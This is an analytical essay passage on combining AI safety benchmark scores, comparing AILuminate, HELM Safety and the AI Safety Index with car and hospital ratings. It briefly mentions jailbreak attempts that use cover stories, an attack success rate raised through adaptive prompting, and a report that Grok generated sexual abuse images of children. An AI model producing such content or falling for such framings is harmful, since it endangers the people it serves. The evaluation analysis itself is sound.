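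Exposure also depends on the system. People who want help with weapons will look for a chatbot that provides it, so A would attract the requests it handles badly. They can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, ten attempts will get at least one harmful answer from A more than 99 percent of the time, and from B 72 percent of the time. B is safer on a single request, but a persistent attacker would probably get what he wanted from either.

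#### Rare catastrophes

Expected harm is an average, so very different dangers can have the same expected harm. Suppose a shopping assistant causes 1,000 units of harm every year through small frauds. A laboratory assistant causes none in most years, but each year it has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that causes a million units of harm. Both have an expected harm of 1,000 units a year. A government could reasonably prefer the shopping assistant, because it can compensate the victims of fraud and learn from each case, but might never recover from the disaster.

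Those who reject this preference, and think that equal expected harm should count equally, still have trouble estimating that harm, because neither a clean record nor a clean test can rule out a rare disaster. A chatbot that refuses all 12,000 test prompts about biological weapons could still, at 95 percent confidence, fail on as many as one such request in 4,000. If a single failure is as bad as a million frauds, the expected harm of each request could be anything from 0 to 250 frauds, so even a perfect test result is almost useless as an estimate of harm.

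Expected harm therefore works best for injuries that are frequent, moderate and well recorded, such as falls on a hospital ward. For explosions like the one at Texas City, the figure depends mainly on engineers' estimates, and a precise total will make those estimates look more reliable than they are.

### When only rankings can be compared

Compilers who have no common unit may use only the rank order on each indicator and ignore the size of the differences. They then don't have to decide how many points on fraud equal one point on weapons, but they lose a lot of information. Ranks show that A beats B on three of the four indicators but not that B's lead on the fourth is much larger than any of A's leads.

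With three or more systems there is a deeper difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in his work on voting. His impossibility theorem applies to safety scores if we treat each indicator as a voter and each system as a candidate, as the OECD handbook does. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and that meets three conditions:

- If every indicator places one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
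- The overall order of any two systems depends only on how the indicators order those two.
- No single indicator decides the overall order regardless of all the others.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of them when there are at least three systems to rank.

Majority voting shows how combining rankings can fail. Suppose three systems rank, from safest to least safe, P, Q, R on fraud; Q, R, P on hate; and R, P, Q on weapons. P beats Q on two indicators, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. The majority preference is circular, so it doesn't identify a safest system.

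Points for position avoid the circle but break the condition about pairs. Under the rule proposed by the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, the last of four systems gets no points from an indicator, the next gets one, and so on up to three. The handbook reproduces an example by Peter Fishburn with seven indicators:

| Number of indicators | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | R, Q, P, S |
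| 2 | Q, P, S, R |
| 2 | P, S, R, Q |

P wins with 13 points, followed by Q with 12, R with 11 and S with 6. If S, the worst of the four, is taken off the market and the points are recounted, R has 8, Q has 7 and P has 6. The order of the other three has reversed, although none of them has changed.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings and must handle every possible pattern of disagreement, so it does not rule out a single safety score. Expected harm falls outside the theorem because it uses the size of each harm. Where the indicators largely agree, the patterns that cause problems may never occur. The theorem does imply that a compiler who cannot defend any set of severities will not get a trustworthy overall order simply by switching to ranks.

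A compiler could also drop the condition that no single indicator may decide the whole ranking. In an election that would be a dictatorship, but it is easier to defend for safety. A regulator might rank chatbots by their record on weapons alone and use the other indicators only to break ties. In a general index, this would conflict with the handbook's advice to keep every indicator below half of the total weight.

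### Floors and caps in existing ratings

Most publishers want a score that is stricter than the mean but more lenient than the minimum. They can set a floor, which every component must reach before the whole can earn a given grade, or a cap, which limits the overall grade when a particular component is poor.

Euro NCAP's car ratings depend mainly on minimum scores. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the assessment into four stages, each worth 100 points. Safe Driving covers features such as seat-belt reminders and driver monitoring, Crash Avoidance covers technologies such as automatic braking, Crash Protection covers what happens to people in and around the car, and Post-Crash Safety covers rescue. Under the full thresholds, a car needs at least 80 percent in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, 60 for three, 50 for two and 40 for one. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score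 principle".

Euro NCAP set lower thresholds for Safe Driving in 2026 and 2027, and for Crash Avoidance in 2026 only, to give manufacturers time to adapt. A hypothetical car with 60 percent for Safe Driving and 100 percent in every other stage would get five stars in 2026, four in 2027 and three once the full thresholds apply, although its average under the protocol's weights would stay at 92 percent. A car with 80 percent in every stage would average only 80 percent but get five stars each time.

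With floors, as with AILuminate's grades, a tiny difference near the threshold can change the result. Euro NCAP makes this slightly worse by rounding each stage's score down, so 79.9 points count as 79. To make the rating more stable, it lets a car use up to five surplus points from one stage to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one, but only among the first three stages. Safe Driving and Crash Protection are not neighbours, so surplus points from one cannot directly make up a shortfall in the other.

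The limit is sensible because technology in neighbouring stages can address similar crashes. Good brakes and good airbags, for example, both protect against the same injury. This reasoning doesn't justify letting a clear rescue manual make up for a weak door pillar, and the rule doesn't allow it.

Within a stage, however, Euro NCAP simply adds the points. Rear impact is worth 5 of the 100 points for Crash Protection, so a car could lose all 5 and still be far above the floor. To prevent the worst results of this, the protocol caps a car at four stars if any of the listed parts of a crash-test dummy, such as the driver's chest or neck, has a red result after all adjustments. Another rule withholds points for braking for pedestrians in frontal collisions unless the car also does reasonably well at limiting injuries to the people it hits.

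The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, rates hospitals from one to five stars. It sorts its measures into five groups: mortality, safety of care, readmissions, patients' experience, and timely and effective care. It combines the group results into a summary score, then uses a statistical method called K-means clustering to group hospitals with similar scores into star categories. Until CMS added a cap to the ratings, a hospital could get five stars even if its safety was among the worst in the country, provided it did well enough in the other groups.

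CMS's fact sheet *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (21 November 2025) sets out a two-stage change to hospital star ratings. For the 2026 ratings, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety of care can have at most four stars. From 2027, every hospital in that quarter instead loses one star, though none falls below one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with results on at least three safety measures, because CMS did not want to penalise hospitals on too little evidence.

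The cap has had very little effect on the overall ratings. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) reports that it limited the ratings of 15 of the 3,203 hospitals rated in 2026, while 385 received five stars. Hospitals that were excellent overall but poor on safety were evidently rare. The 2027 rule, which takes away one star, will affect many more hospitals. According to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, CMS calculated from 2024 data that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the one-star reduction would have lowered the ratings of 459, or about one in six.

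These rules still leave large gaps. A Euro NCAP-style floor is a fixed standard that every car could in principle meet. CMS's cutoff is relative, so a quarter of the hospitals it compares will always fall below it, even if all of them become safer. Some will lose a star for being slightly less safe than others, and in a bad year a dangerous hospital could keep its star because enough others were more dangerous.

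The requirement for three safety measures also exempts many hospitals from the cap, however poor their safety. CMS's figures for 2026 imply that 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals, or about 26 percent, had fewer than three. Many are small, so it seems reasonable for CMS not to judge them on a few cases. But a hospital with no usable safety data can still receive an overall rating, and patients cannot tell from its stars that safety was left out.

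### One number or a profile

The alternative is a profile, which sets the component scores side by side and leaves the reader to combine them. Defenders of a single number reply that readers have to combine them somehow to make a single choice, such as which hospital to go to or which chatbot to buy for a school. If the publisher provides no overall score, a newspaper will probably invent one, and it may choose the weights less carefully. The OECD handbook adds that an overall figure is easier to understand than a long list of indicators and can make governments more accountable to the public.

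Those are real advantages, but the handbook also warns that a composite can "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. A later OECD publication says that users often misinterpret such indexes because they lack information about how the indexes were produced. A profile makes that kind of mistake less likely, because anyone who sees A's four pass rates will notice the 60 percent, which the composite score of 0.893 doesn't show.

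Buyers can sometimes choose from a profile without any weights. A chatbot that passed 90 percent on everything would be better than B for every buyer. When there is a trade-off, as between A and B, the profile shows it, and the bank and the chemical company can each apply their own exposures and severities.

Separate judgements are also more useful to whoever has to fix the system. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that one pass-or-fail label can cover failures with different causes, such as a lack of ability, excessive caution, or confusion over which text in a prompt is an instruction. He therefore records task success, compliance with policy, visible risk and several other judgements separately. In a small pilot with 54 model outputs, 36 fully achieved the task and 46 complied with the policy. At least ten outputs, then, complied with the policy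 without fully achieving the task, and under a single label each would have counted simply as a pass or a failure. Reynolds explicitly declines to offer his results as a universal safety score.

The pilot also shows that a profile is demanding to produce, since each judgement needs its own reliable marking. When Reynolds had three AI models mark the outputs, with two different amounts of information, none of the six combinations recognised more than two of the eleven cases he had labelled partial successes. Profiles are also less precise, because each category has a smaller sample. A test of 12,000 prompts can estimate an 88 percent pass rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but if the prompts are divided equally among twelve categories, the margin for each is about 2 points. Someone who then compares two equally safe systems category by category, at the usual 95 percent level, has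 a 46 percent chance of finding at least one difference that isn't there. Profiles also let advertisers choose which figures to quote, and A's developer would no doubt prefer to quote its three scores of 99.

On balance, the argument from decisions shows only that each decision needs one verdict, not that everyone needs the same number. A school can reject every chatbot that scores below 95 percent on self-harm and choose among the rest on price. Euro NCAP also uses different rules for different purposes, with minimum scores determining a car's stars and a weighted average deciding the best car in each class each year.

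Many readers will never study a profile, however, so a publisher has good reason to offer them an overall grade. The most defensible version sets minimum scores for the components whose failure the others cannot offset, prints the component scores beside the grade, and marks any grade that a minimum or cap has lowered. Medicare does not mark capped hospitals on the website where patients look up its star ratings, and CMS has no plans to do so, although a hospital can work out from its own summary score whether it was capped. A patient comparing two four-star hospitals therefore cannot tell from the stars that one would have had five if its safety had not been among the worst in the country.

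## What AI safety scores count and what they leave out

The safety scores that AI developers, buyers and journalists quote measure different things. AILuminate grades a chatbot on its responses to hazardous prompts. HELM Safety, run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages a model's results on five tests. The AI Safety Index grades whole companies, and its reviewers see the HELM Safety results along with much other evidence. A model's poor result on one HELM Safety test can therefore be offset by better results on the other four, and then by the other evidence behind the company's grade.

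### AILuminate

MLCommons commissioned 1,000 of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025):

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property
- hazards that depend on the context: sexual content and specialised advice

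Half of the prompts are direct requests for something harmful. The other half imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and adds a cover story, such as being a safety researcher.

Each of the twelve hazards has the same number of prompts, and so the same weight. Every violating response also counts the same, so defaming a living person counts against a system as much as giving instructions for nerve gas. Suppose the reference system gives 240 violating responses, 20 of them to weapons prompts. A system that gives 119, all to weapons prompts, gets "Very Good" overall although it fails 11.9 percent of those prompts. Its separate grade for weapons would be "Poor", since 119 is nearly six times 20.

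Grades also depend on the choice of reference system. MLCommons uses the worse of the results from the two best-scoring small models as its reference. This guarantees that at least two such models earn "Good" or better, but it makes the standard more lenient than using the best model's result would. In MLCommons' published grades for 15 systems, mostly from 2024, four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". One of the four was Gemma 2 9b, a small Google model, which means it gave at most half as many violating responses as the reference. If the best small model had been the reference, a system that matched the actual reference would have earned "Fair" at most.

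A relative grade can also look reassuring on a test that is hard for every system. MLCommons' draft results for its newer jailbreak benchmark mark the scale at 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 percent, which are half, one and a half and three times a reference rate of about 15.4 percent. If these are the grade boundaries, as they appear to be, a system can earn "Good" while giving violating responses to more than one prompt in five.

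The AI models that mark the responses make mistakes too, mostly by flagging acceptable responses as violations. They do this often because MLCommons designed them to miss as few violations as possible. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the same bias affects the reference system, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. Some effect remains, however. Suppose the marking models flag 1 percent of acceptable responses and catch every violation. A system with a true violation rate of 1 percent will then score about 2 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 2 percent will score about 3 percent. The ratio of the system's rate to the reference's rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the system drops from "Very Good" to "Good". Even a flawless system would score 1 percent, ten times the fixed limit of 0.1 percent for "Excellent".

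MLCommons still lists the safety test as version 1.0. It also lists the jailbreak benchmark, a version 0.5 draft that covers text and text combined with images. Version 1.1 of the safety test added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Tests are also being developed for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions.

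### HELM Safety

HELM Safety scores each model from 0 to 1 on five datasets and averages the results. HarmBench tests resistance to jailbreaks, and SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly harmful requests. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. AnthropicRedTeam draws on people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, and XSTest checks whether a model is helpful as well as harmless. Two AI models judge the answers on every dataset except BBQ, where an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

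The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reprints the results for eight models as of the end of May 2026. The results for five of these models are enough to show what the mean can hide.

| Dataset | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
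| BBQ | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Printed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek's model and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 have almost the same mean score but very different weaknesses. DeepSeek's model is easier to jailbreak and does much worse on social bias. GLM 5.1 has a perfect bias score, which offsets in the mean an XSTest result about half as good as DeepSeek's.

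Gemini's printed mean of 0.87 leaves out its score of zero on BBQ. The mean of all five scores is 0.70. Leaving BBQ out may have been right. Blind guessing on its three-choice questions would score about 0.33, so a zero probably means that the scoring program could not read Gemini's answers. But Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also far below guessing, and Mistral's mean includes it. Without BBQ, that mean would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80. Readers can find this difference in treatment only by recalculating the means.

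### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety here means being prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Only four indicators measure how models behave on standard tests. Others cover whistleblowing policies, military contracts, and whether the company answered the Institute's questionnaire.

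The Institute's staff compile the evidence, mostly from public documents, and send it to seven outside experts. Each expert grades the domains that match their expertise, on a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The Institute does not fix the weights of the indicators within a domain, so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. Two experts who agree on every fact can therefore give different grades. The Institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between B and D.

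The Index's table shows how the second average can hide a company's relative strengths. Z.ai ranks above xAI, although xAI has the better grade in two domains and Z.ai in only one.

| Domain | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D- |
| Current harms | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D |
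| Overall | D- (0.88) | F (0.65) |

Z.ai ranks above xAI overall because of their scores on current harms. In that category, a reviewer criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual abuse images of children and been used for "nudifying" people. That seems a good reason for a failing grade. But a regulator who used the overall ranking to judge which company does more to look for dangerous capabilities would get the wrong answer.

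Weighting the domains equally also favors the leaders, because their high grades in some domains offset low grades in others. Anthropic came first with a C+, helped by a B+ for information sharing, but earned only a D+ for existential safety. If the weakest domain set the overall grade, much as the worst score does in Euro NCAP's car ratings, Anthropic would have a D+ and six of the nine companies would fail. OpenAI's overall grade is also uncertain. The Index lists its score of 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text, where the grade scale puts C+ at 2.3.

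According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and one of the Index's indicators favours companies that keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) private. The objection is partly valid for that indicator, but it does not explain Mistral's test results, because DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of their leading models and both did much better than Mistral on HarmBench.

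### From a test to a company's grade

HarmBench shows how little influence a single test can have on a company's grade. It is one of five datasets in HELM Safety, which is one of nine indicators in current harms, which is one of six domains in the Index. If reviewers gave the nine indicators equal weight, which they need not do, HarmBench would account for

1/5 × 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/270

of the overall grade. If they also converted test scores into grades in strict proportion, a company whose model went from the worst possible HarmBench score to the best would gain about 0.016 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

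Jailbreaks probably affect the score more than this, because other indicators in the same domain test for related weaknesses. TrustLLM, another suite of tests, covers resistance to jailbreaks, and a set from the Center for AI Safety includes attacks on AI agents. This overlap makes it harder for a serious weakness to disappear in the overall score. But a flaw common to all such tests would affect several indicators at once, and reviewers could mistake the indicators' agreement for independent confirmation.

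An aggregate score can also contain errors from the scores it combines. The Index also uses AIR-Bench, a Stanford test with 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The Index gives Gemini an average of 0.77 on AIR-Bench, but Gemini's scores on the test's four parts range from 0.81 to 0.85, and no weighted average of them could be that low. A reviewer who looked only at the averages would have thought Gemini did worse than its part scores suggest.

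The same grade can also rest on different evidence. Meta and DeepSeek both received a D- for current harms, but DeepSeek had results on all four sets of benchmarks and Meta's model, Muse Spark, had none. Meta's grade must therefore reflect other things, such as its record on child safety.

### What the designers left out, and why

Bevan and Hood's four parts of performance make the gaps in these scores easier to compare. The examples below are a selection, and classifying a gap as unmeasured or excluded is partly a judgement about what the designers intended.

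| Part of performance | AILuminate safety test | HELM Safety | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-measured | Responses to plain, single requests | Responses to plainly harmful requests | Whether a company has published a policy or signed a pledge |
| Poorly measured | Specialised advice, judged by its disclaimer | Social bias, judged by exact matches | Quality of a company's safety plans |
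| Unmeasured | Long conversations, expert attackers, bias | Harm from an AI agent's actions | Security of model weights, safety culture |
| Excluded | Environmental impact, refusal of harmless requests | Conduct of the developer | Most older and smaller models |

AILuminate's designers give practical reasons for the benchmark's limits. Ghosh and colleagues say that testing single exchanges allows a precise assessment of immediate dangers and that longer conversations can wait for later versions. MLCommons leaves out bias because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions. The prompts are artificial because collecting real ones from malicious or vulnerable users would be almost impossible without invading their privacy.

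The test simulates users with at most a basic knowledge of safeguards, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get many more unsafe responses. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. The draft jailbreak benchmark covers part of this gap.

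The disclaimer rule requires medical and legal advice to carry a disclaimer, but doesn't require the advice to be correct. A chatbot can pass after recommending a dangerous dose of a drug if it also suggests consulting a doctor, but it fails if it gives the correct dose without a disclaimer. Checking only for the disclaimer makes marking easier and more consistent, but a patient can learn very little from the result about whether the advice is safe.

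Ghosh and colleagues are unusually open about such problems. They publish a checklist of ways a benchmark can mislead, with possible remedies for each. One problem on the list is that prompts may not reflect the variety of real use. The remedies are to collect prompts from deployed systems, from the wider research community, or from users in realistic laboratory conditions. Ghosh and colleagues mark all three as not adopted.

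The assessment standard also follows American cultural norms. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) says that models give better answers about the Global North than the Global South. The consortium planned to release a first culturally specific benchmark to researchers in summer 2026.

The Index is limited mainly because it depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that is merely secretive, and it can't verify individual companies' claims. Because it chose indicators on which it could identify meaningful differences, it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, which they rarely discuss in public. The Index also omits harms such as psychosis associated with chatbots, damage to education and concentration of power, because they are hard to quantify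 or to attribute to one company. The Institute accepts that its evidence "likely understates the true scope of harm".

These are good reasons for designing the scores this way, but they are not evidence that the measured parts of safety can represent the parts left out. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless intend AILuminate's top-level grade to help non-experts decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Each of those decisions also depends on the parts left out.

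### A review of 210 benchmarks

Gaps are common in AI safety benchmarks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and coded each by the kinds of risk it covers, how it quantifies risk, and how its measurements are linked to harm in the world. They classified the risks by whether safety testers are aware of them and whether anyone has good evidence of how they arise.

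| Group | What the group contains | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Recognised risks with established evidence, such as familiar jailbreaks | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Recognised risks that researchers do not yet understand well, such as new forms of jailbreak | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety testers usually overlook, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
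| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

The last figure is less damning than it looks, because a fixed test can hardly include a question about a danger nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues reply that researchers can still search for surprises, such as by having language models write new tests or by letting many AI agents interact. Such searches are valuable, but they don't produce a stable score for comparing systems, so it is not surprising that few of them are benchmarks. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, which is harder to excuse because a paragraph would be enough.

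Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 percent, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their levels. In 143 benchmarks, each test is a single exchange with the model. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but a few mistakes would not change the overall pattern. Most benchmarks record how often a model fails, but estimating expected harm also requires data on severity and exposure, which they do not provide.

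### Weighting failures by how common requests are

To supply the missing exposure, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by the share of real requests that fall into the same category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the four printed results do not follow from the formula, so the last column gives recalculated values for all four.

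| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The printed figure for violence cannot be right, because it exceeds the prevalence, and a model cannot fail on more requests than it receives. The corrections reverse the order of the two largest problems. Failures on violence are nearly ten times as common as failures on sexual content in the printed table, but failures on sexual content are about six times as common in the corrected one.

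The researchers' main point still holds. All four refusal rates are above 0.8, yet the corrected frequency for sexual content is about 800 times that for self-harm. A plain average of the refusal rates does not reflect this difference.

The method assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's prompts. This is doubtful, because AIR-Bench uses prompts written to violate policies, while many real conversations about violence or sex are harmless. Expected harm also depends on severity as well as prevalence. Judged by prevalence alone, self-harm looks like the least important of the four categories, although a single failure there could contribute to a death. Self-harm would be the larger problem if one failure there were more than about 800 times as bad as one on sexual content.

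Yu and colleagues include severity in an estimate of copyright liability. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6 percent failure rate on HarmBench's copyright prompts. They assume that about 1 percent of queries are relevant attempts to bypass safeguards, that 0.2 percent of the resulting failures lead to legal action, and that each case costs about $31,600. On a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, this comes to roughly $14,000. The researchers treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and most of the inputs come from outside the benchmark. Copyright is also one of the easier harms to price, because courts award damages in dollars.

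The researchers apply a similar method to conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that causes injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because the researchers assumed that OpenAI's platform accounted for 59 percent of use and Anthropic's for 3 percent. A regulator with few inspectors would have reason to start with OpenAI. The ratio shouldn't affect a parent's choice between the two for one child, because it mostly reflects how many other teenagers use each one.

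## Whether safety benchmarks measure one thing

HELM Safety's mean of 0.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro could measure a general tendency to behave safely that affects the model's results on all five datasets. Or it could be an accurate average of five results that don't reflect any shared property.

If a general tendency produces a model's results on safety benchmarks, a good result on fraud is some evidence about weapons, and even about dangers that no dataset covers. If the aggregate score only adds up unrelated results, readers can't generalise from it to dangers that the benchmarks don't test.

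### Traits and indexes

A trait causes the results on the items that measure it. When a pupil gets better at arithmetic, she gets more sums right. The components of an index make up its total. The usual example, which *Formative and Reflective Models* also uses, is socioeconomic status, built from education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves a man's socioeconomic status but doesn't change his education. Measurement theorists call items that measure a trait "reflective" and the components of an index "formative".

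The items in a trait measure should rise and fall together, but the components of an index don't have to. A spelling test, which measures a trait, measures much the same thing with 49 words as with 50, but removing income from an index of status changes what the index measures.

Brauer, Day and Graham add in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct* that a construct (the attribute a test is meant to measure) may be only a label for things that correlate without a common cause. "Safety" could be a trait, an index or such a label, and a table of scores can look much the same in each case.

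### What makes a score valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct it is meant to measure. Theorists disagree about what it requires. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set two conditions for a test to be valid for measuring an attribute: the attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause, not just correlate with, variations in the test results.

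Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses an imaginary coding benchmark to show that a precise benchmark can fail to measure what it was designed to measure. The benchmark's scores are stable, and it passes every internal check. But its designers took the items from a popular tutorial website, and the models that do best are those that had the website in their training data. The scores differ because of what the models memorized, not how well they code.

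In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane applies the word "valid" to the claims people make from a score. Kane says they should state each inference that leads from the test responses to the final decision, then ask how plausible it is. A school that chooses a chatbot because of its HELM Safety score infers that the AI judges marked the answers correctly, that the prompts resemble what pupils will type, and that the five datasets belong in one average. Kane also holds that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate the use of that score. A score could accurately measure how reliably a chatbot refuses adults who ask for weapons and still be a poor basis for the school's choice.

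Borsboom's and Kane's views can be combined. Stanford AIMS Lab defines validity by Borsboom's conditions and treats the gradual collection of evidence as the way to establish it. But the two views differ on indexes. If no single trait of safety exists, then no test can validly measure it by Borsboom's standard, though a safety index can still support a particular decision by Kane's. Anyone who publishes a safety score therefore needs to say whether it is meant to measure a trait or to support a particular decision.

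Benchmark designers often leave unclear whether their benchmark measures one thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 61 percent were described as measuring a composite of several abilities. Only 53 percent came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

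Only about 8 percent of these benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figures describe the wider field better than they describe safety testing. The coding also required much judgement, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. This difficulty probably also explains Gemini's score of zero on BBQ, a bias test in HELM Safety.

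### A scale for models and prompts

To find out whether a benchmark could be measuring one trait, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, tries to explain the whole table with a few numbers. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

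P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's position on a hidden scale, usually called its ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A program estimates all these numbers together from the table.

In an invented prompt, a user who claims to be a security trainer asks for a fraudulent email. The table shows how often models at three ability levels would refuse if the prompt had a difficulty of 1 and discriminated well (a = 1.5) or badly (a = 0.3).

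| Model's ability θ | Chance of passing, a = 1.5 | Chance of passing, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% |

An ordinary pass rate counts passes on both versions equally, even though a pass on the first is good evidence that a model is on the upper part of the scale and a pass on the second is hardly evidence of anything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* notes that the number of passes contains all the relevant information about ability only if every item discriminates equally well.

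The theory also explains why very easy items do little to distinguish models. An item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. An item that a model passes 99 percent of the time provides about one twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item, and adding more such items barely helps rank the models.

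A difference in difficulty between topics is easy to mistake for a second trait. If every chatbot does worse on weapons than on fraud, the weapons prompts may simply be harder. But if a single scale explains the results, and the chance of passing each item rises with a model's position on that scale, the higher model must have the better chance on every item. In the earlier example, chatbot A was better at refusing to help with fraud and chatbot B was better at refusing to help with weapons. If those pass rates are exact, no single scale of this kind can produce them.

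### Testing for a single dimension

Factor analysis applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It looks for a small number of hidden dimensions, or factors, that would explain why results on different tests correlate. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

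A single factor can produce only some patterns of correlation. Suppose there are four tests, and write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second. With one factor, r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, because each side is the product of the same four loadings. If the first two tests correlate at 0.8, the last two also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.1, then r₁₂ × r₃₄ is 0.64 and r₁₃ × r₂₄ is 0.01, so one factor cannot account for these correlations, though two factors can.

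Observed correlations contain sampling error, so researchers measure how badly one factor fits and how much a second or third would improve the fit. They cannot keep adding factors until the fit is good, because extra factors also fit the noise. They usually compare the fit with conventional thresholds or test whether each added factor explains more than it would in random data.

A loading can also be negative. For example, a test of patience and a test of irritability might measure one dimension from opposite ends. Tests can therefore measure a single dimension and still make a poor average.

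### Eight benchmarks and at least two dimensions

The largest study of this kind on AI safety is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They collected responses from up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every retained item.

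One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent. The single factor fitted very badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit where values below 0.06 count as a close fit. The researchers chose three factors and named them after the benchmarks that loaded on each.

| Factor | Benchmark | What the benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
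| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests |
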